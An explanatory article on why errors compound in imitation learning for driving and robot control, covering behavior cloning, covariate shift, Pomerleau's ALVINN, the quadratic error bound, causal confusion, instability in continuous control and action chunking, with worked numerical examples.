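# Compounding errors in imitation learning and the case for letting a human decide when to take over

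## Learning by copying an expert

Imitation learning is a group of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it. Engineers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to put into rules. For example, most adults can keep a car in its lane, but hardly anyone could write a program that gives the right turn of the wheel for every view through the windscreen. Bagnell (2015) uses driving as a main example in *An Invitation to Imitation*. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements, traces imitation learning back to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s.

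The approach has a weakness that appears only when the system acts on its own. Small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never faced, and the recordings contain no examples of what to do in them.

### Terms and notation

Suppose a car must stay in its lane on an otherwise empty road. Its state s at any moment is its distance from the lane's center, its angle to the road, its speed and the bend ahead. An action a is what the controller does next, in this case setting a steering angle. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions. The image a controller receives from a camera may omit important parts of the state, such as the speed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) nevertheless treats whatever the controller receives as the full state, and the definitions below do the same.

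The expert is the human driver, with policy π*. Nobody can write π* down, but we can watch the driver or ask what they would do. The novice is the policy in training. A demonstration records one full run by the expert, as the sequence of states and the action the expert took in each.

The horizon T is the number of steps in a run. A controller that picks a steering angle ten times a second has T = 600 on a one-minute drive. Each step has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. For the car, the cost is 1 when it is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. The total cost J(π) is the sum of these costs over a run, averaged over many runs because the road, the wind and the sensors vary. A policy that leaves the car outside its lane 3 percent of the time on average has J(π) = 18.

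One more quantity matters more than the rest. Let a policy drive many times and tally how often each state comes up. The result is the policy's state distribution, d_π. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the average, over the T steps of a run, of the distribution of states at each step. With it they write the total cost compactly:

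J(π) = T × E[C(s, π(s))], where s follows d_π and E stands for the average.

The policy enters this formula twice, because it picks the action in each state and also determines how often the car reaches that state. For a good driver, d_π* is concentrated around the center of the lane, with almost no weight near the edge.

### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to train the novice is behavior cloning, which treats copying as ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from labeled examples. The expert drives while a computer stores each camera image with the steering angle at that moment. These state–action pairs are pooled and shuffled, which discards the order of events. Without further help from the expert, a training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, using a small batch of pairs at a time, until its steering angles are close to the recorded ones.

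To measure "close", behavior cloning needs a stand-in for the true cost, since the recordings seldom include one. Ross and colleagues call it the surrogate loss, ℓ(s, π). It can be 1 where the novice picks a different action from the expert and 0 where they agree, or, for a steering angle, the squared difference between the two. Behavior cloning then searches for the policy that minimizes

E[ℓ(s, π)], where s follows d_π*.

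This procedure is sound if the examples are independent of one another and those seen in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Supervised learning usually makes this assumption, called "i.i.d." for short. It is often reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, because the program's reading of one patient's X-ray doesn't affect the next patient's image. An engineer can then hold back some labeled images, test the program on them, and use the result to estimate how well it will do in the clinic.

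The car's owner, however, cares about E[ℓ(s, π)] where s follows d_π, the distribution of states the car reaches when the novice drives. In the earlier expression, the expert drives and the novice's predictions have no effect on the car. Ross and colleagues point out that one cannot simply minimize the owner's quantity instead, because without a full model of car and road, the only way to find out d_π is to let the policy drive and see where it goes, and every change to the policy during training changes d_π as well.

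### How a small error moves the car off the road

An initial error is almost unavoidable. Santana lists the usual causes: a network too small to reproduce everything the expert does, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays between command and movement, and demonstrators who overshoot or hesitate.

Suppose the novice steers one degree too far to the right. A moment later the car is 20 centimeters right of center. The pool has few images like the next one, so the next steering angle is a little less reliable. If that angle is also too far to the right, the car is soon half a meter off center, where the pool has next to no images. The novice then has to extrapolate from images taken at the center, where the recorded angle was mostly close to straight ahead. That angle is now wrong, so the car continues toward the edge, even though no single steering command was badly off.

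The car gets a fresh image ten times a second, so it has many chances to correct itself, but a new image helps only if the policy maps it to the right correction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) says that feedback lets current robots respond to deviations but doesn't ensure that the demonstrations they learned from cover the situation they are now in.

Bagnell describes a controller that was trained on demonstrations to drive a car in a video game, using a linear formula to compute the steering angle from the screen image. The car soon drove off the road, and even with more demonstrations it still fell off the track three or four times a lap. A linear predictor turned out to be adequate for this game, so the formula was not too simple. The controller had not overfit either, since its error on held-back data was close to its error on the training data. Bagnell's explanation is that in imitation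 learning one error makes the next more likely, whereas errors in supervised learning are independent of each other. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) had already given a bound on the resulting damage, which grows with the square of the horizon.

### ALVINN and the missing examples

Before Dean Pomerleau had trained ALVINN on a human driver, he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. In *ALVINN*, his 1988 conference paper, he wrote that a network trained on real images while a person drives would also need examples of returning to the center after a mistake. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, each labeled with the curvature that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The pictures deliberately showed the road from many positions and angles, including off-center ones. After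 training, the network chose a curvature within two output units of the correct one on about 90 percent of new simulated images, and it drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

By 1990 Pomerleau had switched from artificial roads to training the network on a person's driving. Drawing the artificial roads had taken about six hours of computer time, and those for highways or open country would have been far harder to produce. In the new method, a person drove the van for about five minutes at roughly four miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the steering. Pomerleau called this training "on-the-fly" in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. As he had foreseen, five minutes of competent driving showed the network almost nothing about how to return to the middle of the road, because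 a competent driver stays there.

His remedy was to have software generate 14 more views from every camera image, showing the road as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. The driver's steering angle would have been wrong for these positions, so a simple steering model calculated a new one that would take the displaced van to the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver had been heading for. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) later described a more regular version, with seven shifts to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters. The original image and its 14 variants then replaced 15 older images in a store of 200. Training from this store also kept a long straight stretch from crowding out what the network had learned about bends.

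The resulting networks drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path and a lined two-lane highway, including stretches of road that were not in the training data. It is hard to tell how much the shifted images contributed, because Pomerleau reports no comparison run without them. In the three papers from 1988 to 1991, he anticipates the failure to recover and presents the cure along with it, but later authors tend to describe the failure as an accident he witnessed. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), for example, says that he observed the car steering toward the edge of the road and failing to recover.

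### New states, same correct actions

This problem is now called covariate shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines it as a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it encounters in deployment. Imitation learning uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the states occur with different frequencies but the right action in each state stays the same. For example, a car half a meter right of center should steer gently left whether the expert or the novice is driving, but the expert never drifted that far and so never demonstrated the correction.

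Covariate shift differs from a change in the task. If the car is shipped to a country where traffic keeps to the other side, the correct action changes even in states that the demonstrations cover very well, and the old labels become wrong. Under covariate shift, the old labels are all still right, but too few of them cover the states that now matter, so one can keep every demonstration and add more.

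The shift can also have causes other than the novice's own mistakes. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but swerved from side to side when he sent the van back the other way, with the ditch on the left. The network had learned to rely on the ditch more than on the faint edges of the road. The task was still to stay on the road, and only the views had changed, because a person had turned the van around. Imitation differs from this case because the policy can cause the shift itself, just by driving on a road it knows.

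Laskey and colleagues split a cloned policy's error into two parts by adding and subtracting a term. The novice's loss on its own runs equals its loss on the expert's runs plus a remainder, which is the effect of the shift. In an invented example for the car, the novice would disagree with the expert at 6 of the 600 steps in the expert's runs and disagrees at 90 of the 600 steps in its own, so the shift accounts for 84 of the 90 disagreements. A test on held-back demonstrations measures only the 6, so a cloned policy can get an excellent score on it and then leave the road.

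Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift explains every failure. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) discusses cars whose policy receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking now were nearly always braking a tenth of a second ago, so "repeat the last action" predicts the recordings very well. In use, one mistaken touch of the brake leads the policy to brake again, and the car goes on braking. De Haan and colleagues (2019) argued that such a policy has mistaken a correlate of the expert's action for its cause, and proposed tools from causal inference. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing relevant was hidden from the policy in those experiments. They argue that plain cloning would have learned the right rule from unlimited data covering every state, but that with limited data or a limited model, errors collect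 exactly where feedback makes them worse. They therefore see the stuck brake as an especially visible case of covariate shift. That seems the better account where the policy's inputs contain what the expert reacted to, though Spencer and colleagues grant that an unobserved cause would spoil cloning even with unlimited data.

The expert's demonstrations lack correct actions for states the expert avoids. Bagnell argues against filling this gap with examples of every state, because the set of possible images is far too large and a model of realistic size may be unable to do well on all of them anyway. The useful examples come from states the novice will reach, and someone or something has to supply the right action in each. Pomerleau could calculate it with a geometric formula because he knew the camera's position above a flat road. There is no comparable formula for how a driver should respond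 to a wobbling cyclist or how a robot hand should save a slipping cup.

So the labels usually have to come from the expert, who can provide them in more than one way. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the novice drives and the expert gives the right action for each state along the way. In *InfraVLA*, a September 2026 project on robots that navigate with the help of cameras in their surroundings, a supervisor takes over once the robot has left the demonstrated path and steers it back. Only the way back goes into the training data, not the drift before it. The supervisor is a path-planning program in simulation and would be a person on a real robot. Both methods add labels where the demonstrations had none, but they label different states and require very different work from the human.

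## How small errors grow with the length of the task

Labels for the states a novice reaches cost an expert's time, so it matters how much harm the drift does without them. Ross and Bagnell put an upper limit on that harm. Their theorem, in the form Ross and colleagues give it, starts from the novice's error rate ε. This is the share of steps in the expert's own runs at which the novice would choose a different action:

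If E[ℓ(s, π)] = ε, where s follows d_π*, then J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here ℓ counts disagreements, so an engineer can estimate ε from held-out demonstrations. If each mistake added one unit of cost and did not affect later steps, the extra cost would be Tε. The theorem's upper bound is T times as large.

### Why the horizon counts twice

The proof compares two cars, one driven by the expert and the other by the novice. Both start in the same state and meet the same gusts and bumps.

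1. While the novice keeps choosing the expert's action, the two cars stay in identical states and their costs are equal.
2. Let ε_i be the chance that the novice disagrees with the expert at step i of an expert's run. The cars can part for the first time at step i only if the novice disagrees in the state the expert's car is in, so the chance of this is at most ε_i.
3. After they part, assume the worst, which is that the novice's car pays the full cost of 1 at step i and at every later step. That makes T − i + 1 steps, which is never more than T.
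4. The extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T). The average of the ε_i is ε, so their sum is Tε and the whole expression is T²ε.

*Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) gives the same argument in algebra, splitting each step into two cases, one where the novice has made no mistake so far and one where it has made at least one. One factor of T comes from the number of opportunities for a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin.

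Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, has a shorter proof. Let the expert drive the first part of a run and the novice the rest, then move the handover one step later. The total cost changes only if the two disagree at that step, and by at most T. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end, one step at a time, gives T²ε again. In this proof the price of a disagreement depends on how the novice drives afterwards. Held-back demonstrations reveal how often the novice disagrees, but they contain no information about that price. (The proof for DAgger reverses the order, with the novice driving first and the expert taking over, so the price there depends on how well the expert can recover.)

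Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε measured on the novice's runs. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't help judge behavior cloning, because that method keeps the error low only on the expert's runs.

For a one-minute drive with T = 600, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the novice very rarely disagrees with the expert. If the novice disagrees at 1 percent of the expert's steps, the bound T²ε allows 3,600 extra steps outside the lane, although the run has only 600 steps. The bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, or one disagreement per run. To guarantee no more than six extra steps outside the lane, ε would have to be 1 in 60,000, or one disagreement in 100 minutes of driving. If errors merely added up, one disagreement every ten seconds would give the same guarantee.

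### One mistake, never repaired

In step 3's worst case, every step after the car's first mistake is bad. Suppose a car on course makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is then 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over T = 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected bad steps. If the car got back on course at once after each mistake, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1, almost fifty times less.

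The bad steps in this average are concentrated in a few runs. About 90 percent of the runs contain no mistake, and the others have 51 bad steps on average. An engineer who watches ten test runs has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes.

The gap widens with the length of the run:

| Steps (T) | Bad steps if the car recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
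| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the damage. On much longer runs the growth becomes linear, because almost every car has already gone wrong and each further step can add only one more bad step. At T = 100, the damage is about half of T²ε because a first mistake comes, on average, near the middle of the run. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture gives a tighter sum than T²ε, ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is 5.05 for T = 100.

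### The bound is tight

Ross and Bagnell found a task in which a cloned policy reaches this upper bound, so the bound is not too pessimistic, at least for the worst tasks. Sokolov and Janson both work through the example, which has three states and two actions.

Suppose a car starts at a fork. The expert turns left onto the correct road, then drives straight for the rest of the run at no cost. Anyone who fails to turn left takes the wrong road, where each step costs 1. The expert would turn left again on the wrong road but is never on it, so the demonstrations contain no images of that road. The novice turns left at the fork with probability 1 − εT and otherwise goes straight. After the fork it always goes straight, as the expert does in every demonstration.

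On the expert's runs, the novice can disagree only at the fork, which is one step in T, and it does so with probability εT. Its average error per step is therefore exactly ε, and a test on held-out expert runs would show nothing unusual. In use, the novice takes the wrong road with probability εT and stays there for about T steps, so the expected number of steps on the wrong road is about T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it misses the turn in one run out of ten and spends an average of about 10 steps per run on the wrong road.

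If the same novice made all its mistakes at the last step of the run instead, it would have the same ε but an expected cost of 0.1. Even in a task this simple, the same held-out error rate can therefore go with expected costs that differ by a factor of a hundred. Spencer and colleagues show that the expected cost of cloning can grow quadratically with the length of the task even where one correct action would bring the car back, because the novice has no example of that action.

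Kääriäinen had found the same growth in 2006 in a problem with no vehicle at all, as Ross and colleagues note. A program labels the items in a sequence, using its previous label as an input. In training, that previous label is always correct. Sokolov's version makes all the true labels in a sequence the same, so the program should simply repeat itself, and it fails to do so with probability ε at each step. After one slip it goes on repeating the wrong label until a second slip happens to cancel the first. The expected number of wrong labels is

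T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is close to T²ε/2 when ε is very small. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 it comes to 4.7, a little below the 4.9 for the car that never recovers, since some mistakes here repair themselves by luck. On very long sequences it levels off at half of all labels.

Both examples prove that no bound that grows more slowly than T²ε holds for every task. They do not show how many real tasks behave this badly.

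### When more demonstrations are enough

Plain cloning often works in practice, and Spencer and colleagues try to explain when it should. They assume for simplicity that the novice has unlimited demonstrations, and sort tasks into three regimes based on whether the novice's model can represent the expert's policy and which states the expert visits.

In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, meaning that the novice's model class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, ε then goes to zero, and so does T²ε. The demonstrations leave out the edge of the road, but a novice that always agrees with the expert on the expert's states never gets there. The advice for this regime is to collect more demonstrations and use a flexible model. How many demonstrations are needed, and how that number depends on the horizon, is a separate question.

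The "Goldilocks" regime covers tasks where the expert isn't realizable, so some error always remains, but where the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Perhaps the human driver is half a meter off center in one image out of 1,000, while the novice is there in one out of 50. The novice then visits this state 20 times as often. Spencer and colleagues call the largest such ratio over all states C, the density ratio. They also use u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. For a cloned policy they prove

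J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

The novice visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, so its error rate on its own runs is at most Cε. Each error adds at most u to the cost, so over T steps the extra cost is at most TuCε. The older bound still applies, so the smaller of the two can be used. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 5 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 10. Once C times u reaches T, the new bound gives no improvement. C depends on where the novice goes, so it isn't known until the novice has driven, and it may rise on longer runs because the novice has more time to wander.

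An interactive expert isn't strictly necessary in the Goldilocks regime, because the recordings already contain the right action for every state and only their proportions are wrong. If the novice is half a meter off center 20 times as often as the expert in simulation, the training algorithm can count each image recorded there 20 times. A model that can't avoid all errors then makes them where they do less damage. Retraining changes where the novice goes, so the procedure has to alternate between simulation and reweighting. Spencer and colleagues prove that this removes the factor C, apart from a penalty for errors in estimating the ratios.

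In the hard regime, the expert isn't realizable and never visits some of the states the novice reaches. C is infinite there, and reweighting fails because there are no examples from those states to reweight. Ross and colleagues met this problem in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The novice was a set of four linear classifiers, one for each button, that used features of the last few screen images. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against one because no recording showed how to get away. The team collected 5,000 examples in each of 20 rounds, but the clone's average distance stopped improving as they added more of the planner's recordings. Linear classifiers almost certainly can't reproduce a planner that sees the future, so this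 task seems to meet both conditions of the hard regime.

The novice needs new labels from an expert only in this case, and even an available expert can't help if the mistake is irreversible. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which no action undoes the mistake, and the error of every method they consider, including DAgger, can then grow to T²ε.

The border between the Goldilocks and hard regimes is less clear with a real dataset. Five minutes of driving at ten images a second gives 3,000 images. If the expert is in some state once in 10,000 images on average, and we treat images as independent, the recordings have a 74 percent chance of containing no example of it. The novice is then no better off than in the hard regime, even though the expert does visit the state. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real applications belong in the Goldilocks regime, but they report no density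 ratio from a real car or robot.

### The car that brakes because it was braking

Drift toward the edge of the road is easy to picture because the car visibly moves into unfamiliar places. A policy can also get stuck in place.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates. A novice that sees several recent images can infer the car's last action from them, and it might learn the rule "repeat the last action". In a one-minute recording with 600 steps and one change of light, this rule is wrong at only one step, so it is 99.8 percent accurate. In use, the car never leaves the light. If the light turns green halfway through, the car stays stopped for the remaining 300 steps. T²ε is 600 here, the whole length of the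 run, so this failure is within the theorem's bound.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the network trained with the dashboard visible drives worse, even though it has more information. It learns to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

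The network has mistaken the light for a cause of the expert's braking, when the two are only correlated. In the recordings, the light and the next braking action go together because both follow from what the expert was doing a moment earlier. Once the novice is driving, its own actions switch the light on and off, so the light no longer predicts what an expert would do. If somebody could set the light at will and watch the expert, they would see that the light has no influence on the expert's braking.

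To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the novice's input in five standard tasks: two simulated control problems and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a symbol on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-back demonstrations, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower error on the held-back demonstrations but scored lower in the game.

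Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game. The policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better, but the one without them drove nearly twice as far and needed fewer than half as many interventions. It also had about half as many collisions, though those counts varied widely.

Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with an error about three times smaller for a simulated cheetah and nearly forty times smaller for a humanoid. A clone that only smooths the expert's movements would also be easier to predict, so this result alone doesn't establish copying. Some of the cloned cheetahs never started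 moving, which is stronger evidence.

Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing relevant was hidden from the policy. They use a standard statistical criterion that compares what the expert does in a state that occurs on its own with what the expert would do if an experimenter set up the same state. They argue that the two match in the tasks de Haan and colleagues used, so the failure must come from limited data or a limited model.

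The red light example shows how this can happen. A rule that looks at the light is right at all 600 steps of a recording and the copying rule is right at 599, so only one step per recording favors the correct rule. Unlimited data and thorough training would distinguish the two, but with only a few recordings, or training that stops early, the learner may well keep the copying rule. De Haan and colleagues found that many more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap, which is consistent with this explanation.

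Spencer and colleagues also trained clones with the previous action as an extra input, using 25 expert runs for each task. On MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found a clear loss, the clone scored −105.4 with the extra input and −107.8 without it, while the expert scored −99.6. Higher scores are better, so the extra input did no harm there. It may have hurt a simulated walking robot, whose score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied so much between runs that it's hard to tell. Their tables include no Atari games or driving tasks, so they can't be used to check the evidence closest to real cars.

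The causal and distribution-shift explanations overlap. De Haan and colleagues themselves describe causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift, and their remedy would make sense under either explanation. They train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then test different subsets in the task and keep the one that earns the most reward. On MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, this method correctly discarded the previous action after tens of runs. But discarding that input also removes the feature whose distribution shifts most, so the success isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The causal explanation is useful mainly because it helps engineers identify which inputs to suspect, namely those that the policy's own actions change.

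### Benchmarks that cloning already solves

Plain cloning can do well on the tasks researchers use to compare imitation methods, though it should do poorly if errors compound badly. Spencer and colleagues tested it on seven of these tasks, using experts that were themselves programs trained by trial and error. Cloning matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole. It scored 4,605 on the simulated cheetah, where the expert scored 4,487, and 5,349 on the walking robot, where the expert scored 5,496. Its weakest result was on a four-legged "ant", where it reached about 80 percent of the expert's score and varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable ones by training harder and changing the model.

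These results are consistent with the theorem because the expert in each benchmark is a policy that a neural network can represent. That puts the tasks in the easy regime, where ε is close to zero and very little error can compound. But the results weaken a common kind of evidence for compounding, because when a new method beats cloning on such a task, the researchers may have trained the clone badly. A high score for cloning is equally weak evidence that compounding is harmless on a real road, where the driver knows things that the camera doesn't show.

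Better evidence comes from tasks in which the expert can do something the novice's model can't fully copy, such as the *Mario* experiment and Ross and colleagues' kart-racing game. In the kart-racing game, as in Bagnell's account, extra laps didn't help cloning because most of the laps were very similar. Both experiments used linear models, however, and a modern network might do better on the same recordings. They show that compounding happens and that more of the same data may not fix it, but they don't show how common it is with today's models.

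Spencer and colleagues want new benchmarks with adjustable difficulty, in which the expert and the novice have different kinds of model. They propose scoring each novice by how often it disagrees with the expert on the novice's own runs, and comparing new methods with carefully tuned versions of cloning and DAgger. Counting disagreements works well for a game with four buttons but badly for a steering wheel or a robot's joints, because a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. Even an excellent driver would have an ε close to 1, which makes T²ε useless. The error has to be measured by how far apart the actions are, and small differences can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

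## Drift in continuous control, and remedies that need no supervisor

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why a novice can't learn to match a steering angle exactly. Suppose the right angle depends only on the car's position across the lane, a number between 0 and 1, and changes no faster than the position does. From n exact examples, the novice can get within about 1/n of the right angle on average. In the worst case, though, it is still at least slightly wrong at almost every position it hasn't been shown, however large n is.

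In the proof of the T²ε bound, the two cars would therefore separate at the first step. Rounding every angle to the nearest degree could make exact matches possible again, but it introduces a small error that can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

What becomes of a small error depends partly on whether the system is stable. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, while a pencil balanced on its tip falls over. To make this precise, take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if, for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

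‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k ≤ t} Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖.

The first term is what remains of an initial difference, and the sum is what remains of differences between the actions. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a deviation of 1 centimeter shrinks to 0.35 centimeters in ten steps. If no action is off by more than δ, the action errors cause a total deviation of at most 10δ, however long the run.

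That seems to rule out compounding only because it assumes a limit on the novice's errors. The novice's actions depend on the state, so if it responds to a small deviation with the wrong correction, the next deviation is larger, and so is the next wrong correction.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen in tasks that look harmless. The system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. A learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small value ε. In use, however, any novice that is also smooth, deterministic and without memory has, in at least one of these tasks, an error of at least a constant times

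1.05^T × ε,

until the error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the novice is. The factor is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. It doubles every 14 steps, so for each 14 steps added to a task, the novice would have to be twice as accurate to end up with the same error. The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, and even if it knows the cost of every state. Adding random noise to the novice's actions doesn't help either, if the noise is the same in every state.

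The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y. With one choice of the numbers in the proof, the first coordinate moves like this, where u is the part of the action that acts on x:

- System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u
- System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u

Both systems settle down when left alone, but System 1 does so only because x also pushes y, which then pulls x back. In the demonstrations that start in this part of the task, x is always 0 and both experts choose u = −0.75y, so the recordings are identical. A novice that copies them learns u = ax − 0.75y, where the data don't determine a because x never varies.

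Copying the expert's response to y has cancelled the pull that kept System 1 stable. Each step now multiplies x by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by −0.875 + a in System 2. The first expert would use a = −1.5 and the second a = 0.875. Each value removes a deviation in one step in its own system but makes it 2.375 times as large in the other. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which still lets a deviation grow by almost 19 percent per step in both systems, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. The first deviation comes from runs that start elsewhere, where the novice can only approximate the irregular curve that the right action follows.

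A learner that knew which system it was in could avoid all this by rejecting any policy that makes the system unstable. A novice that can keep track of time could also avoid it by alternating between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875, which returns x to zero within two steps in either system. Simchowitz and colleagues describe this method and two others, one using abrupt jumps in the policy and the other using randomness that depends on the state. When they trained a network by ordinary cloning on a simulated version of their task, its error on held-back demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Purely random actions did better than every trained policy, because they let the system settle by itself.

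If the system is unstable when left alone, none of these remedies works in general. Errors then compound by a factor of 2^T for any learner that has only the expert's recordings, even one with memory. Ten more steps would therefore require a learner about a thousand times as accurate. The 2^T factor requires a state with enough coordinates, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

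Both results depend on demonstrations that leave out some direction. If x had varied even slightly, the recordings would have revealed a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning is safe if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around the usual path, the expert keeps the system stable and the novice is already fairly accurate. The novice's error in use is then at most proportional to T times its error on the expert's data, plus a small term for states at the edge of the covered region. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert. But a good driver stays close to the usual path, so the recorded states have little spread.

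### Acting in chunks

Most robot policies now use action chunking, which means they predict the next k actions from one image and carry out some or all of them before using another. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 relies on it. This seems odd, since the robot acts without new camera images for up to a second at a time.

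Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that a novice can do better by ignoring the camera while it carries out a chunk of actions. During the chunk it can't react wrongly to a deviation, and a stable system shrinks the deviation by itself. If the chunks are long enough, the deviation shrinks so much before the next image that one wrong reaction can't bring it back to its earlier size. The novice's error in use is then at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on T. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot has to carry them out. A policy that predicts ten actions, performs only the first and then predicts again doesn't get this benefit.

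Chunking adds no states to the data, and it assumes that the machine is stable without feedback from the policy. A robot arm usually meets this condition if the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A car doesn't meet it, because if it points one degree off course at 100 kilometers per hour and the steering wheel is held straight, it moves about half a meter farther from the center of the lane every second.

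A shorter horizon, a common explanation for the benefit of chunks, can't account for the gains Lazzati and colleagues measured on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Chunks do shorten the horizon, since a run of 600 steps with chunks of ten involves only 60 decisions. But Lazzati and colleagues also tested a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on an image from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy. The ordinary policy succeeded in 68.9 percent of runs, the chunked one in 89.2 percent and the delayed one in 94.0 percent.

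Their explanation is that an older image shows a state in which less error has built up, so it looks more like the demonstrations. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove a worst-case factor of 2^T for an ordinary policy and about (k+1)^(T/k) for both chunks and delays of k steps. With T = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 3 × 10^10, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

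Delay explains only part of chunking's advantage. On Tool Hang, a harder simulated task, the ordinary policy succeeded in 28.0 percent of runs, the delayed one in 51.6 percent and the chunked one in 75.2 percent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to an effect similar to averaging several models, since a chunked policy combines predictions from images of different ages. When they used the chunked network to choose one action at a time, each from an image of random age, it succeeded in 71.8 percent of runs.

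### Drift or the expert's memory

Chunks may also help a policy handle pauses, a problem that has little to do with drift. In one set of recordings that Lazzati and colleagues examined, a person opening a drawer stops at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it pulls with some probability, and it may wait far too long. A chunk that covers the whole pause avoids this.

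Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main benefit. They wrote two control programs to serve as experts for a simulated robot that picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. One chooses each action from the current and previous states alone. The other also has hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. The novices received the last two images, predicted 15 actions (1.5 seconds at ten actions a second) and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before using a new image.

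With 200 demonstrations from the program without memory, the novice did best when it used a new image after every action, and longer chunks generally made it worse. With 200 demonstrations from the other program, or from a person, chunks of medium length worked best. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between memoryless programs and people.

If chunks help mainly by limiting drift, a novice trained on data that reduces drift should need them less. Zeng and colleagues tested this in two ways on the table-leg task, first by varying the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. With 100, even the novice that copied the memoryless program did best with chunks of four actions. From 200 upward, more data shortened the best chunk length only slightly.

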